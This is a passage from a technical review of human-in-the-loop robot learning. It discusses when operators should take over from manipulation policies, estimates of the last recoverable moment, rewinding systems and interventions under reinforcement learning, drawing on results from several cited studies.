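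The harm depends on how the training method uses the labels. Sirius would lose ten good steps after the takeover at step 240, which hardly matters when the robot has plenty of other examples of carrying. Action preference optimization would train the robot to avoid those steps. After the takeover at step 340, both methods would train the robot to repeat the 90 faulty steps, and Expert Intervention Learning would score them as good enough. HG-DAgger would avoid these mistakes because it never uses the robot's steps.

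If the rule marked the last 100 steps as mistakes, it would be exactly right for the takeover at step 340, but it would also mark 90 correct steps before the takeover at step 250. No window based on the visible tilt would help if the real cause was a poor grasp several seconds earlier, as when the robot held the earbud at the wrong angle.

A method with a fixed window works better when operators take over at a consistent time, whether early or late. If every operator waits about five seconds, engineers can measure the delay and set the window to match. If some operators step in at once and others wait, no single window length will suit every takeover, and engineers would do better to estimate each delay separately or leave the robot's own steps out of training.

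## How late a robot can still be rescued, and what rewinding changes

The instruction to wait until just before irreversible failure only works if someone can tell when that is. In the peg example, the peg always falls at step 360, so the last chance to save it is easy to identify. On a real robot, an attempt can become hopeless before anything looks wrong. Several groups have tried to measure when this happens by returning to the same moment many times in simulation. Others have built robots that move back to an earlier position, so an operator who notices an error late can still start the correction early.

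### Estimating the last recoverable moment

The method starts from a failed attempt and looks for the last point at which help would have worked:

1. Run the policy in a simulator and save the complete state every few steps.
2. After a failure, restore one of the saved states and try one kind of help from there. The help may be nothing more than letting the policy continue.
3. Repeat this several times with small random disturbances and count the successes.
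4. Do the same for the other saved states, and take the latest one from which the help succeeds often enough.

Let Q(s_t, a) be the probability that help a leads from state s_t to success before the deadline, and let τ be the required success rate. The last recoverable moment for that help is then

- H(a) = the largest t for which Q(s_t, a) ≥ τ

Because H depends on a, an attempt has no single last recoverable moment. A skilled person can sometimes recover easily from a state that is hopeless for the policy alone.

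In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used this method on two VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, running 128,340 simulated continuations in all. They set τ at one half. They ran only four trials per state, or 16 near the boundary, so a few lucky successes could make a hopeless state look recoverable. To guard against this, they used a cautious estimate that counted a state as recoverable only if at least three of four trials, or ten of 16, succeeded.

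They compared two kinds of help. In one, the policy continued. In the other, the robot first performed a fixed manoeuvre that ignored the scene. The arm paused, put down and released whatever it was gripping, backed away and returned control to the policy within 20 to 30 steps. The table shows how many failures had at least one recoverable state.

| Policy | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with scripted recovery |
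|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise added to its actions | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, stronger noise added to its actions | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, the scripted recovery more than doubled the number of failures that the robot could still recover from. Thirteen of these failures had a last recoverable moment under both kinds of help. The script shifted that moment by a median of 40 steps, making it later in 11 cases and earlier in two. But 32 of the 66 failures had no recoverable state under either kind of help.

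The other rows show that the script can also make rescue harder. With π0.5, it made the median last recoverable moment earlier, from step 90 to step 70, and under the noisy policies fewer failures were recoverable with the script than without it. This may be because the manoeuvre uses up time and can put down an object that the robot was holding correctly.

#### An invisible and movable boundary

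The last recoverable moment may pass without any visible sign. In the 14 OpenVLA-OFT failures that were recoverable by continuing, the median last recoverable moment was step 44 of 220. When the robot tried to grasp an object and later dropped it, this moment typically came 7 steps after the first grasp attempt and 34 steps before the drop. At 20 steps per second, an operator who waited for the drop would be 1.7 seconds too late for the policy to recover alone. A person might still be able to pick the object up, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did not test human help.

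The chance of rescue can also rise again after falling. In a closer study of 20 failures, with 32 trials per state, the scripted recovery's success rate did so in eight. For instance, a gripper jammed against a bowl might be easier to free a second later. An operator therefore cannot assume that a rescue that looks difficult now will soon be harder.

The time limit also affects how late a robot can be rescued. Every failed attempt in *RESCUE* ran out of time at step 220, so some states were unrecoverable only because too few steps remained. In another test with π0.5, each continuation got a fresh time limit as long as a typical successful attempt, and the last recoverable moment moved by a median of 30 steps. A laboratory that gives its operators as long as they need would probably find that robots can be rescued later than these results suggest.

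The same method could measure the last recoverable moment for human operators, but it would require about 7,100 rescue attempts to test 66 failures with 27 saved states each and four attempts per state. A binary search would test about five states per failure and reduce the total to about 1,300, but it assumes that once a state is unrecoverable, all later states are too. *FailPoint-X* does not provide this measurement, even though its operator rescued thousands of failing robot runs, because the operator could retry from the same frame until a rescue worked.

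### The point of no return

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured a related quantity, the point of no return. They examined 51 failures by OpenVLA on ten longer simulated tasks. They restored saved states and let the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the earliest tested state after which the estimated chance of success never again exceeds 10%. With four trials per state, this means that no continuation succeeds from there on.

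*RESCUE* marks the last state from which help works at least half the time, whereas the point of no return marks the start of near-certain failure. There may be a stretch between the two in which a rescue occasionally works. An operator told to act just before failure becomes irreversible is aiming for the end of that stretch, where the odds are already poor. Telling the operator to act just before a rescue becomes unlikely is safer, though that moment is no easier to see.

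Rogers and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could warn of failure before the point of no return. The monitor reads the policy's internal activity and estimates the probability that the attempt will fail. It raises an alarm when the estimate reaches a threshold twice in a row.

| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Median warning before the point of no return |
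|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The warning times cover only the failures in which the alarm came in time. Requiring more certainty before raising an alarm reduced false alarms, but two thirds of the failures were then detected too late or not at all. Human operators face a similar trade-off when they wait for clearer evidence, although their error rates may be quite different. Sudden jumps in the monitor's estimate were of little use as a last-minute signal, since 83% of them came after the chance of success had fallen to 10% or less.

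These points of no return are rough estimates. When one of four continuations succeeds, the true success rate could be from about 5% to 70%. The time limit distorts the results here too, because continuations with fewer than 100 steps left almost never succeeded, whatever the state. The randomness can also help the robot recover or make it fail. In one attempt, the robot was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but some randomised continuations shook it free, so the measured point of no return came later. During fast movements, the randomness made the robot drop things more often.

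Automated alarms in *RESCUE* also tended to come late. When the alternative was to let the policy continue, every monitor gave its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the relevant failures. But alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so much of the lateness is due to how early recovery became impossible, and less to any particular fault in the monitors.

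### What a short delay costs

In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly varied the start of a rescue. Their policy generates a goal image of the scene the robot should reach, then moves the robot towards it. Before each attempt, the policy generates a series of these images, from the undisturbed start to the finished task. The simulator then disturbs the attempt by moving the gripper 4 to 10 centimetres sideways, shifting an object or tipping it over. To recover, the robot abandons its current goal image and moves towards one of those generated beforehand.

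In most of their tests, Shin and colleagues started the recovery immediately after the disturbance. In one set of tasks, they delayed it and let the policy keep running in the meantime.

| Delay before recovery | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 73.3% |
| 10 steps | 65.8% |
| 20 steps | 60.0% |
| 30 steps | 61.7% |
| 40 steps | 58.3% |
| No recovery at all | 58.3% |

A delay of 40 steps removed the entire benefit. With 120 attempts in the set, the 95% interval for the 15-point drop is, by a rough calculation, 3 to 27 percentage points. The differences between neighbouring delays could easily be due to chance.

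Shin and colleagues excluded disturbances that made the task physically impossible, such as pushing an object out of reach, so a person could probably have rescued many of the attempts that the robot failed after 40 steps. The result shows how quickly one automatic recovery method becomes less useful. A human operator's chances of rescuing an attempt may fall more slowly.

All three experiments measure rescue while the robot is running. None retrained the policy on rescues from different moments, so they cannot show which rescues are most useful for training. A rare success from a difficult state may still be a useful recording, and an easy rescue may contain nothing the policy needs to learn. For collecting training data, the measurements do show how long an operator can wait and still expect to record a successful correction.

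### The margin an operator needs

Even if the last recoverable moment were known, an operator would have to decide earlier. The latest safe step for the decision is

- D = H − r − h − m

where H is the average last recoverable moment for help from this operator, r is the reaction time, h is the time needed to transfer control and m is an allowance for uncertainty about H. At 20 steps per second, a reaction time of half a second makes r equal to 10 steps.

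Suppose the operator in the peg example needs 15 steps to secure a slipping peg, so H is step 345, and control passes at once, so h is zero. If every peg slipped in the same way, the operator could decide as late as step 335. In practice, some pegs slip faster than others. The next table assumes that the last recoverable moment follows a bell-shaped distribution across attempts, with a standard deviation of 20 steps, or one second.

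| Share of pegs the operator is willing to lose | Allowance m | Takeover no later than | Decision no later than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 steps | step 345 | step 335 |
| 10% | 26 steps | step 319 | step 309 |
| 5% | 33 steps | step 312 | step 302 |
| 1% | 47 steps | step 298 | step 288 |

The allowance for uncertainty soon exceeds the reaction time. A takeover at step 340, which always saved the peg in the original example, would now lose it about 40% of the time. If the operator's reaction time varied with a standard deviation of half a second, the 5% allowance would rise only from 33 steps to 37.

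The real spread may be larger than a second. In *RESCUE*, the middle half of the last recoverable moments with scripted recovery fell between steps 32 and 80. That range covers many scenes, so it probably overstates the uncertainty for a single task that an operator knows well. OpenVLA-OFT's estimates also relied on states eight steps apart, which makes them slightly less precise.

When operators react more slowly, late takeover becomes hard to distinguish from early takeover. The operator in Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues' work on Sirius took about two seconds to react, or 40 steps at this rate. To lose no more than 5% of the pegs, such a person would have to decide by step 272, 1.6 seconds after the tilt becomes visible. An operator who waited until then would take over at step 312, and an equally slow one who responded to the first sign of the tilt would take over at step 280, so the two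 instructions would produce takeovers 32 steps apart instead of 90.

Some robots also need time for the handover. A robot hand with 20 joints can jerk if its fingers suddenly jump to match the operator's. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues therefore have the operator line up their own hand with the robot's, then blend from the robot's last hand command to the operator's over two seconds. There would be no time for this if the robot were about to drop something, so they move the robot back first.

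### Separating the noticing from the lesson

Rewinding lets an operator wait to see whether the robot recovers on its own and, if it doesn't, return it to a point before the mistake and demonstrate the right action from there.

Restoring an earlier state in a simulator resets the robot and every object, while rewinding a physical robot moves only the arm back. In *RESCUE*, all 3,000 test replays in simulation reproduced the robot's recorded joint movements exactly.

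In the peg example, suppose the robot rewinds from step 340 to step 240 and a person straightens the peg in the gripper before the correction begins. The recording then contains 120 steps of alignment and no recovery. A budget of 2,340 human-controlled steps would cover 19 such corrections, compared with 13 if the person took over at step 340 without rewinding. However, each correction would also require the faulty run, the return movement and a pause to straighten the peg, none of which the budget includes.

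#### Genie Centurion

*Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with rewinding for training a two-armed robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot. The robot keeps a record of its last three seconds. When the operator holds down a button on a virtual-reality controller, the robot moves back to a chosen point within that record. In one example, the robot misplaces a slice of ham while making a sandwich, and the operator rewinds it and picks up the ham again. The operator can also take control directly when an error needs no rewinding.

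A separate model detects when the robot has not completed part of the task within a set time and alerts a person to help. This lets one person supervise two robots, but the timeout can come long after the error, so a three-second record would not always reach back far enough. In the peg example, rewinding three seconds from step 340 leads to step 280, when the peg has already been tilting for two seconds.

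The system was tested on making sandwiches, inserting a connector, heating food in a microwave and typing. With the same number of recordings, its final score averaged 0.93, compared with 0.38 for ordinary demonstrations and 0.53 for demonstrations in which people deliberately disturbed the task. The scores include partial credit and come from ten trials per task. Neither alternative used takeovers, so the results show the value of corrections in general.

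A smaller experiment compared direct takeover with rewinding on the sandwich task, starting from a weak policy and from a strong one.

| Correction | From a policy with 20% success | From a policy with 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct takeover | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| Rewinding first | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.01 |

Rewinding gave the worse result for the weak policy and the better one for the strong policy. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak policy first has to learn to recover from its failures. Once it succeeds most of the time, corrections that begin before the error help it succeed on the first attempt and avoid unnecessary movements.

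The way the system stores its data fits this explanation. It labels the rewinding separately and trains the policy only on the human-controlled segments, so the policy never learns the way back. RaC, by contrast, also trains the policy on the movement back.

This is a rare case in which human operators of a physical robot varied where the lesson began. It suggests that the best starting point may change during training, from after the error to before it. But the evidence comes from a single task with few trials, and the later gain of 0.07 needs replication more than the early drop from 0.69 to 0.50 because it is much smaller.

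Rewinding can also make progress look slower. On the typing task, the share of human-controlled frames rose slightly in the last round because the team deliberately used rewinding more. The policy's score still went up, from 0.85 to 0.95.

#### ARMADA

In *Genie Centurion*, a person chooses how far to rewind, whereas *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) lets software choose. The software measures how far the current attempt is from the closest demonstration. If the distance becomes too large, the robot stops and asks for help. It then moves back to the most recent step at which the distance was no more than a fifth of what it was when the robot stopped.

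While the arm moves back, a person restores the scene. This fixes failures that the operator could not undo by steering the robot. If the robot tips over a cup of marbles, the operator cannot gather them with the gripper, but someone can refill the cup by hand. A mug that misses its holder may land on its side, where even a human operator would struggle to pick it up with the robot.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Over three rounds of evaluation, success rose by an average of 25.9%, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The largest differences were on the mug and the towel, where Sirius hardly helped. The comparison is between two complete systems, which also differ in how they detect failures and weight the data.

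Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence with an ablation that removed rewinding and kept the rest of the system. They report noticeably smaller gains without rewinding, which they say helps the robot recover from otherwise hopeless states and lets them collect more useful corrections. The ablation still doesn't separate the effect of returning the arm from that of restoring the scene, and when marbles have spilled, a correction is possible only if the scene is restored.

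Rewinding required more human work at first. ARMADA, which uses rewinding, had a higher intervention rate than Sirius in the first round, but its rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of training, while Sirius's fell by 8.8 points. These rates do not include the work of putting objects back.

The monitor sometimes took a long time to notice early failures. Rewinding makes such a delay less harmful to the robot's learning, because the robot can return to a point before the deviation, but rewinding does not prevent a spill during the delay.

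#### The five-second buffer

The system for dexterous hands keeps a five-second record, which covers 150 control steps at 30 per second. Moving the robot back first allows time for the slow handover and lets the operator spend the first few seconds adjusting without also facing an emergency. The operator then completes the attempt.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues started with 200 demonstrations per task and added two rounds of 50 corrections. The success rate for passing a marker from one hand to the other rose from 10% to 65% after the first round and to 70% after the second. For picking up a marker, uncapping it and writing with it, the corrected policies reached 100%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. On all four tasks, policies trained with corrections did better than policies trained on the same number of episodes that were all demonstrations.

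Comparing by number of episodes favours the corrections because they take longer to collect. The team estimates that 100 corrections take 3.9 hours of work, including resets and watching the robot, while 100 demonstrations take 2.0 hours. In the time needed for the two rounds of corrections, an operator could have recorded about 195 more demonstrations. The experiments also did not test takeovers without rewinding, so they show that the whole procedure works but not how much the buffer contributes.

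#### Rewinding without a person

Robots can also rewind by themselves. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the robot retraces its arm's recent motion after a predicted failure and then returns control to the same policy. This method needs no examples of recovery, but it adds nothing to the policy's training. *Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* (2026) describes a system that stops the robot, returns it to an earlier safe step and applies a correction suggested by an AI model. The diagnoses were often too unreliable, while accurate feedback of the kind a human could give substantially improved success, so choosing the correction may be harder than moving the arm back.

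An earlier state is not always the best one to aim for. Shin and colleagues compared their method with one that steered the robot towards images it had seen earlier in the attempt. Average success with those earlier images was 62.3%, compared with 56.3% without recovery and 74.0% with their own method, which let the robot choose among imagined images of earlier and later stages. If an object has moved, going forward from its new position may be easier than recreating the old scene.

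### What cannot be rewound

How much rewinding helps depends on what the robot changed before it stopped.

| What has happened | What remains after the arm returns | What a correction still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper approached badly but touched nothing | The original scene | Nothing more |
| An object moved or fell over | The object in its new position | Someone to put it back, or a correction from the new position |
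| The contents of a cup spilled | An empty or half-empty cup | Someone to clean up and refill it |
| An object turned within the robot's fingers | Fingers in their old position, with the object at a different angle | A fresh start, unless someone can restore the grip |
| A glass jar broke | Broken glass | A new jar |

Because of the fourth case, Zhu, Yao and colleagues did not use takeovers on one of their five tasks, in which the robot rotates a marker within its hand. They could return the fingers to their earlier positions, but not the marker. If the fingers close around an object that has turned or slipped, they may push it further out of place or drop it.

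When an object has only moved, the operator can put it back, which teaches the robot to avoid the error, or leave it in place, which teaches the robot to cope with the consequences. *Recova* trains a recovery policy on human demonstrations of restoring a workable scene, and a separate task policy on demonstrations of the task itself. This could work for a towel that has slipped or a box that has tipped over, but not for a broken jar.

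Putting objects back by hand takes time that is not counted in either the takeover step or the expert-action budget. For this reason, Yu and colleagues consider their procedure a temporary solution. Existing robots can reset a scene automatically only when the task consists of simple, reversible actions, such as picking up and putting down an object.

If every intervention requires a reset, stopping at the first sign of trouble can also be wasteful. *RESCUE* includes a calculation that counts one reset as equal to ten typical successful attempts. The policies failed in 11% to 14% of attempts. Even a detector that caught every failure at the very start could mistakenly stop only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts before it became more wasteful than never intervening. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery reduced the excess effort from real alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, though it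 did not clearly make them worthwhile. The calculation counts the effort of completing tasks and gives no value to training data, so it does not settle when an operator who is teaching the robot should step in.

When a scene can be restored, rewinding makes the exact last recoverable moment less important. If the operator takes over too late and the peg falls, someone can pick it up, and the operator can still demonstrate the alignment from the beginning. The operator with the glass jar still needs the full safety margin, because a broken jar cannot be restored.

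## Takeover timing when the robot also learns from reward

A policy that learns only by cloning gains nothing from an attempt in which it drops the peg. Many robots now also learn by trial and error, so they can learn from the drop. This makes letting the robot fail less wasteful, and it also changes what the robot learns when a human rescues it.

### Reward and the critic

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the attempt went. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise success in camera images. Their robot gets a positive reward when the classifier detects success and zero otherwise. Later studies often try to outperform their system, HIL-SERL.

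A single reward at the end doesn't show which of several hundred actions mattered. The system therefore also trains a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then continues with its policy. Training moves each estimate towards

- r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training then changes the policy to favour actions that the critic rates highly.

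Suppose the robot in the peg example gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task, and γ is 0.999. If the peg stays straight at step 240, success follows 360 steps later, so the action at that step is worth 0.999³⁶⁰, or about 0.70. If the peg tilts and falls, the action is worth 0. From these two attempts, the critic can learn that letting the peg tilt is a mistake, even if no operator shows how to hold it.

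A robot that learns from reward can discover how to avoid an error without an early takeover and how to recover from one without a late takeover, which weakens the main argument for each. Luo and colleagues' robots, for example, picked an object up again after someone forced the gripper open. The researchers attribute this recovery to the robots' own exploration.

HIL-SERL reached 100% success on all its tasks, compared with an average of 49.7% for cloning. On most tasks, the cloned policies were trained using HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and interventions. But human interventions were still essential for some HIL-SERL tasks. Without them, success fell to 48% on inserting a memory card and to 0% on assembling a car dashboard, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30.

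It is less clear how much the failed attempts contribute. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to choose among actions proposed by a cloned policy. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, the robot succeeded 96.3% of the time when the critic learned from all the data and 95.2% when the critic learned only from successful human-controlled data. They found no reliable difference on a harder version of the task. This is a weak test, because neither critic measurably improved on the cloned policy in these trials.

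### How a rescue can mislead the critic

If an operator rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the successful recording includes the robot's mistake. The table shows the value the critic would estimate for the action at step 240 if it learned only from the outcome of each attempt.

| What happens | Steps from 240 to success | Apparent value at step 240 |
|---|---|---|
| The peg never tilts | 360 | 0.70 |
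| The peg tilts, takeover at step 250 | 380 | 0.68 |
| The peg tilts, takeover at step 340 | 520 | 0.59 |
| The peg tilts, no takeover | No success | 0 |

Both takeovers make the tilt seem much less harmful than it is when the robot works alone. With the early takeover, the mistake barely shows, because the attempt loses only 20 steps.

At the takeover, the actual update uses the critic's estimate for the action the policy would have chosen, not for the operator's action. The robot never carried out the policy's action, so the estimate is a guess based on similar data, which may consist mostly of successful rescues. Letting the robot fail from such a state would give the critic data on what happens without a rescue.

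*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method intended to correct this error during training. PACT estimates task progress and looks for a stretch before the takeover where progress went backwards. If the critic rates the robot's action at the takeover above the operator's, PACT lowers the critic's targets for that stretch. On five tasks with a physical robot, PACT raised average success from HIL-SERL's 58.0% to 82.5% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the operator's actions, so the corrected critic may not account for the whole gain. The experiment did not vary takeover time.

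Another approach is to penalize the takeover itself. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1 for the step just before a takeover, so the moment of takeover becomes a training signal whatever the operator does next. In the peg example, the penalty falls on step 249 after an early takeover and on step 339 after a late one. With γ at 0.97, about 76% of the penalty reaches step 240 after the early takeover but only 5% after the late one. With γ at 0.999, over 90% reaches it in both cases.

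Zhang and colleagues designed their critic for operators with inconsistent timing. It estimates a range of outcomes for each action, and the robot favours actions whose worst outcomes are least bad. *Q-OIL* instead gives a bonus for human-controlled steps and uses a second critic to keep that bonus from spreading back to the states before the takeover.

### HIL-SERL's advice to operators

Luo and colleagues advised operators to intervene often at the start of training and less as the policy improves. In their experience, the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They also warned against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because these make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training.

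Their own practice was slightly less strict. They report using long, infrequent interventions while the policy was immature and shorter ones later. In their experiments, training with interventions worked better than training without them, but they did not compare schedules, so the advice to help most at the start is based on experience.

### SiLRI's operating procedure

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, published in December 2025, gives operators more detailed instructions. In it, Zhao, Jin and colleagues introduce SiLRI, a method that combines a critic with imitation. The policy must stay close to the operator's actions in states where people act consistently, but has more freedom to follow the critic where their actions vary.

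The team found that stepping in too often, for example at every minor mistake, can make training less efficient because the policy comes to rely on help. They therefore wrote a procedure for their operators:

1. For the first three to five episodes, the operator takes over fully and completes the task.
2. When the robot first makes a severe deviation, such as moving away from the bin it should be approaching, the operator doesn't help. The robot explores until the episode times out.
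3. If a severe deviation happens twice at the same place, the operator intervenes in the next episode at the earliest point where it began.
4. If the robot fails five episodes in a row, the operator performs the whole task in the next one.

In the peg example, after the initial demonstrations, the operator would let the peg tilt and fall twice, then take over around step 240 on the third attempt. The operator thus either lets the robot fail or intervenes early at a place where it has failed before. The procedure supports restraint, but it never involves waiting until the last recoverable moment to take over.

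The team favours exploration in uncertain states because a physical robot moves slowly and has many possible actions to try. This works only where failure does little harm. The team's robots could move only within set boundaries, and their tasks included folding a rag and closing a bin. With the glass jar, the second step of the procedure would have the robot break two jars before the operator helped.

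Zhao, Jin and colleagues did not test the procedure against another one. They used it to keep conditions the same for all the training methods they compared, and they admit that operators cannot follow it strictly. SiLRI took at most half as long as HIL-SERL to reach 90% success, but that result supports the training method, not the procedure.

The procedure may also put cloning at a disadvantage, because HG-DAgger learns nothing from an episode in which the operator deliberately withholds help. HG-DAgger still did noticeably better than the reward-based methods during the first ten minutes of training, but it then became less reliable. On a task of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, its success fell to 40% as more imperfect corrections entered the data, while SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour.

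#### A skilled and an unskilled operator

The team also tested how much intervention quality matters. They used Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped object into place, and compared two operators. One was skilled at both steering and timing, and the other was prone to mistakes. The skilled operator completed an episode in 99 steps on average, and the other took 125. Each operator trained one policy with SiLRI and one with HG-DAgger.

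Averaged over both operators, SiLRI held a success rate of about 74% between 50 and 60 minutes of training. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at 60 minutes, with a lower confidence bound as low as 40%. This suggests that learning from reward makes a policy less dependent on a good operator. But the experiment had only two operators, who differed in steering as well as timing, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to when they took over.

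#### Recovery after a disturbance

The team then moved objects while the trained robots were working. Over four tasks with 15 trials each, SiLRI succeeded in an average of 68% of trials and HG-DAgger in 22%. HIL-SERL, which like SiLRI learns from reward, succeeded in 20%, partly because it had not learned one of the tasks at all. Trial and error can therefore teach recovery, but not reliably within an hour or so of training.

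### Mulligan's test of when to add the operator

Ankile and colleagues varied when in training the operator started helping. They ran HIL-SERL in simulation on a narrow version of the square-nut task, in which the peg stays in one place. The robot started with 100 demonstrations. A person either took over from the start of training, in one of three ways, or joined only after the policy had begun to succeed. Ankile and colleagues measured success in 50 episodes without help.

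| Operator's role | Steps covered | Operator hours | Steps under human control | Unaided success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent takeovers from the start | 0–130,000 | 6.0 | 47.5% | 0% |
| Occasional bursts from near the start | 0–130,000 | 3.3 | 22.9% | 0% |
| Long takeovers from the start | 0–90,000 | 2.7 | 51.3% | 0% |
| Takeovers only from step 150,000 | 150,000–300,000 | 3.1 | 15.6% | 94% |
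| No operator | 0–300,000 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

With takeovers from the start, the robot's unaided success rate never exceeded 8% in the 91,000 to 131,000 steps of training. The robot also failed all 637 training episodes in which the operator didn't intervene. When trained without an operator, it had reached 26% by step 130,000.

The later operator joined a copy of the unassisted run at step 150,000, when the policy succeeded 36% of the time. The policy then reached 80% success at step 210,000, compared with step 250,000 without help. The final success rates, 94% and 90%, differ by only two episodes out of 50, so the benefit was faster learning.

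Each condition was run only once, and random variation between runs can be large in reinforcement learning. The takeover controls also had a fault. The gripper setting carried over from one takeover to the next, so the operator's first action could open or close the gripper by mistake. In the session with occasional bursts, this happened at 128 of 228 takeovers. The fault affected the whole session with frequent takeovers and roughly the first 62,000 steps of the one with occasional bursts.

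Ankile and colleagues argue that the fault does not explain the poor results, because the session with long takeovers used corrected software and also ended at 0% success. But that session stopped after about 90,000 steps, and policies on this task normally have no success for roughly the first 80,000 steps even without an operator. The long takeovers therefore did not produce early success, but the session ended too soon to tell whether they delayed it.

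Continuing the session with occasional short periods without the operator gave better evidence of a delay. The policy in that session reached 30% success at step 200,000, whereas the run with no operator had reached 30% by step 150,000. The policy in the continued session ended at 78% success.

Lost practice may explain part of this delay. The total includes steps controlled by the human, so by a rough calculation the robot controlled only 68,000 steps in the session with frequent takeovers, 100,000 in the one with bursts and 44,000 in the one with long takeovers. The first and last figures are below the 80,000 steps a robot normally needs before its first success. Comparing sessions at equal numbers of robot-controlled steps would be fairer to early help.

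#### When the policy never begins to succeed

Waiting for the policy to succeed before adding an operator doesn't help if the policy never succeeds. In the broad version of the task, where both the nut and the peg can start in many places, the run without an operator never exceeded one success in 50 over a million steps. Ankile and colleagues added an operator at step 200,000 anyway. After 7.9 operator hours, the policy succeeded 2% of the time without help, down from a peak of 8%.

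The success rate with help rose to 95% near the end of training, but this was misleading because the operator was taking over in 85% to 96% of episodes.

Ankile and colleagues' own system reached 86% on the same task with 68,000 recorded steps, even though operators corrected it from the first round after the demonstrations. It clones the human-controlled data, retrains the policy between rounds of collection and uses the critic only to choose among proposed actions. The harm from early help in the narrow task may therefore be specific to methods like HIL-SERL, in which the policy must learn largely from its own critic.

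#### A second demonstration after a late rescue

Mulligan mainly chooses where episodes should begin, by returning to starting positions from which the robot has failed. In addition, after correcting a serious mistake, such as dropping an object, the operator resets the scene to the same starting position and demonstrates the whole task. The rescue shows how to pick the object up again, and the full demonstration adds how to carry it without dropping it.

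These extra demonstrations helped most at the beginning, when the robots were still learning only by cloning. After the first round, robots trained with them succeeded at inserting a marker into a holder 38% of the time, compared with 14% without them, but the difference had disappeared by the second round. Each demonstration counted towards the same limit on episodes. They added to the recovery data, whereas rewinding in *Genie Centurion* replaced it.

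### Late in the episode or late in training

"Late" can describe two choices. An operator can wait within an episode until failure is close, or can stay out of early training and start helping once the policy sometimes succeeds. These choices are independent, so an operator who joins at step 150,000 of training can still take over half a second after the peg begins to tilt.

| System | When in the episode | When in training |
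|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | When the robot is stuck or heading for an undesirable state | Mostly at the start, then less |
| SiLRI | From the beginning, not at all, or where a repeated deviation began | Full help at first, then only after repeated failures |
| Mulligan's HIL-SERL test | Not compared | From the start, or after the first successes |

Mulligan's result is about how late in training the operator takes over. Its three early protocols differed in how often and how long the operator took over, but none tested how close to failure a takeover should come. SiLRI's procedure does address timing within an episode. When it allows a correction after a repeated deviation, it calls for the operator to make that correction early.

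Some operators take over late in the episode but mostly early in training. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the operator intervened when failure was imminent but still recoverable. The human-controlled share of the data fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. The operator's instructions stayed the same, so the share fell because the policy needed less help. The operator in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* also made no pre-emptive corrections, and returned control as soon as the failure was averted. Each study used one takeover rule for all the training methods it compared, so neither tested whether taking over late in an episode was better than taking over early.

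Mulligan's result also doesn't imply that operators should leave a pretrained robot alone at first. A cloned policy that already succeeds a third of the time does about as well as the simulated robot did when the operator joined, but the simulated robot also had a critic trained on 150,000 steps of experience. A cloned policy just starting to learn from reward may have no useful critic yet, and Ankile and colleagues' test does not show whether early takeovers would help or harm it.

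## Whether operators can follow a timing instruction

An instruction to take over early or late affects training only if it changes when people take over, and there is little direct evidence that it does. SiLRI acknowledges that operators cannot follow its procedure strictly. Some drivers in Zhu and colleagues' study reacted too late to prevent a crash, even though they had a target to aim for.

People given the same instruction can take over at very different times. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices stepped in earlier than people who knew the robot. But by a rough calculation from the published analysis, expertise accounts for only about 7% of the variation in takeover times, while the scenario accounts for about 30%. About 60% of the variation is among people of similar expertise in the same scenario.

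Some participants also regretted their timing. One novice thought they could have stepped in sooner, and an experienced participant thought the robot might have corrected itself if they had waited a little longer. Nobody had asked the participants to act early or late, so the study shows how much timing varies under a loose instruction. A stricter one might reduce the variation.

### Takeovers after stalled progress

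*Q-OIL*, published in November 2026, contains the most detailed measurements of when people take over from a robot arm. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues recruited eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, of which about 40,000 were under human control.

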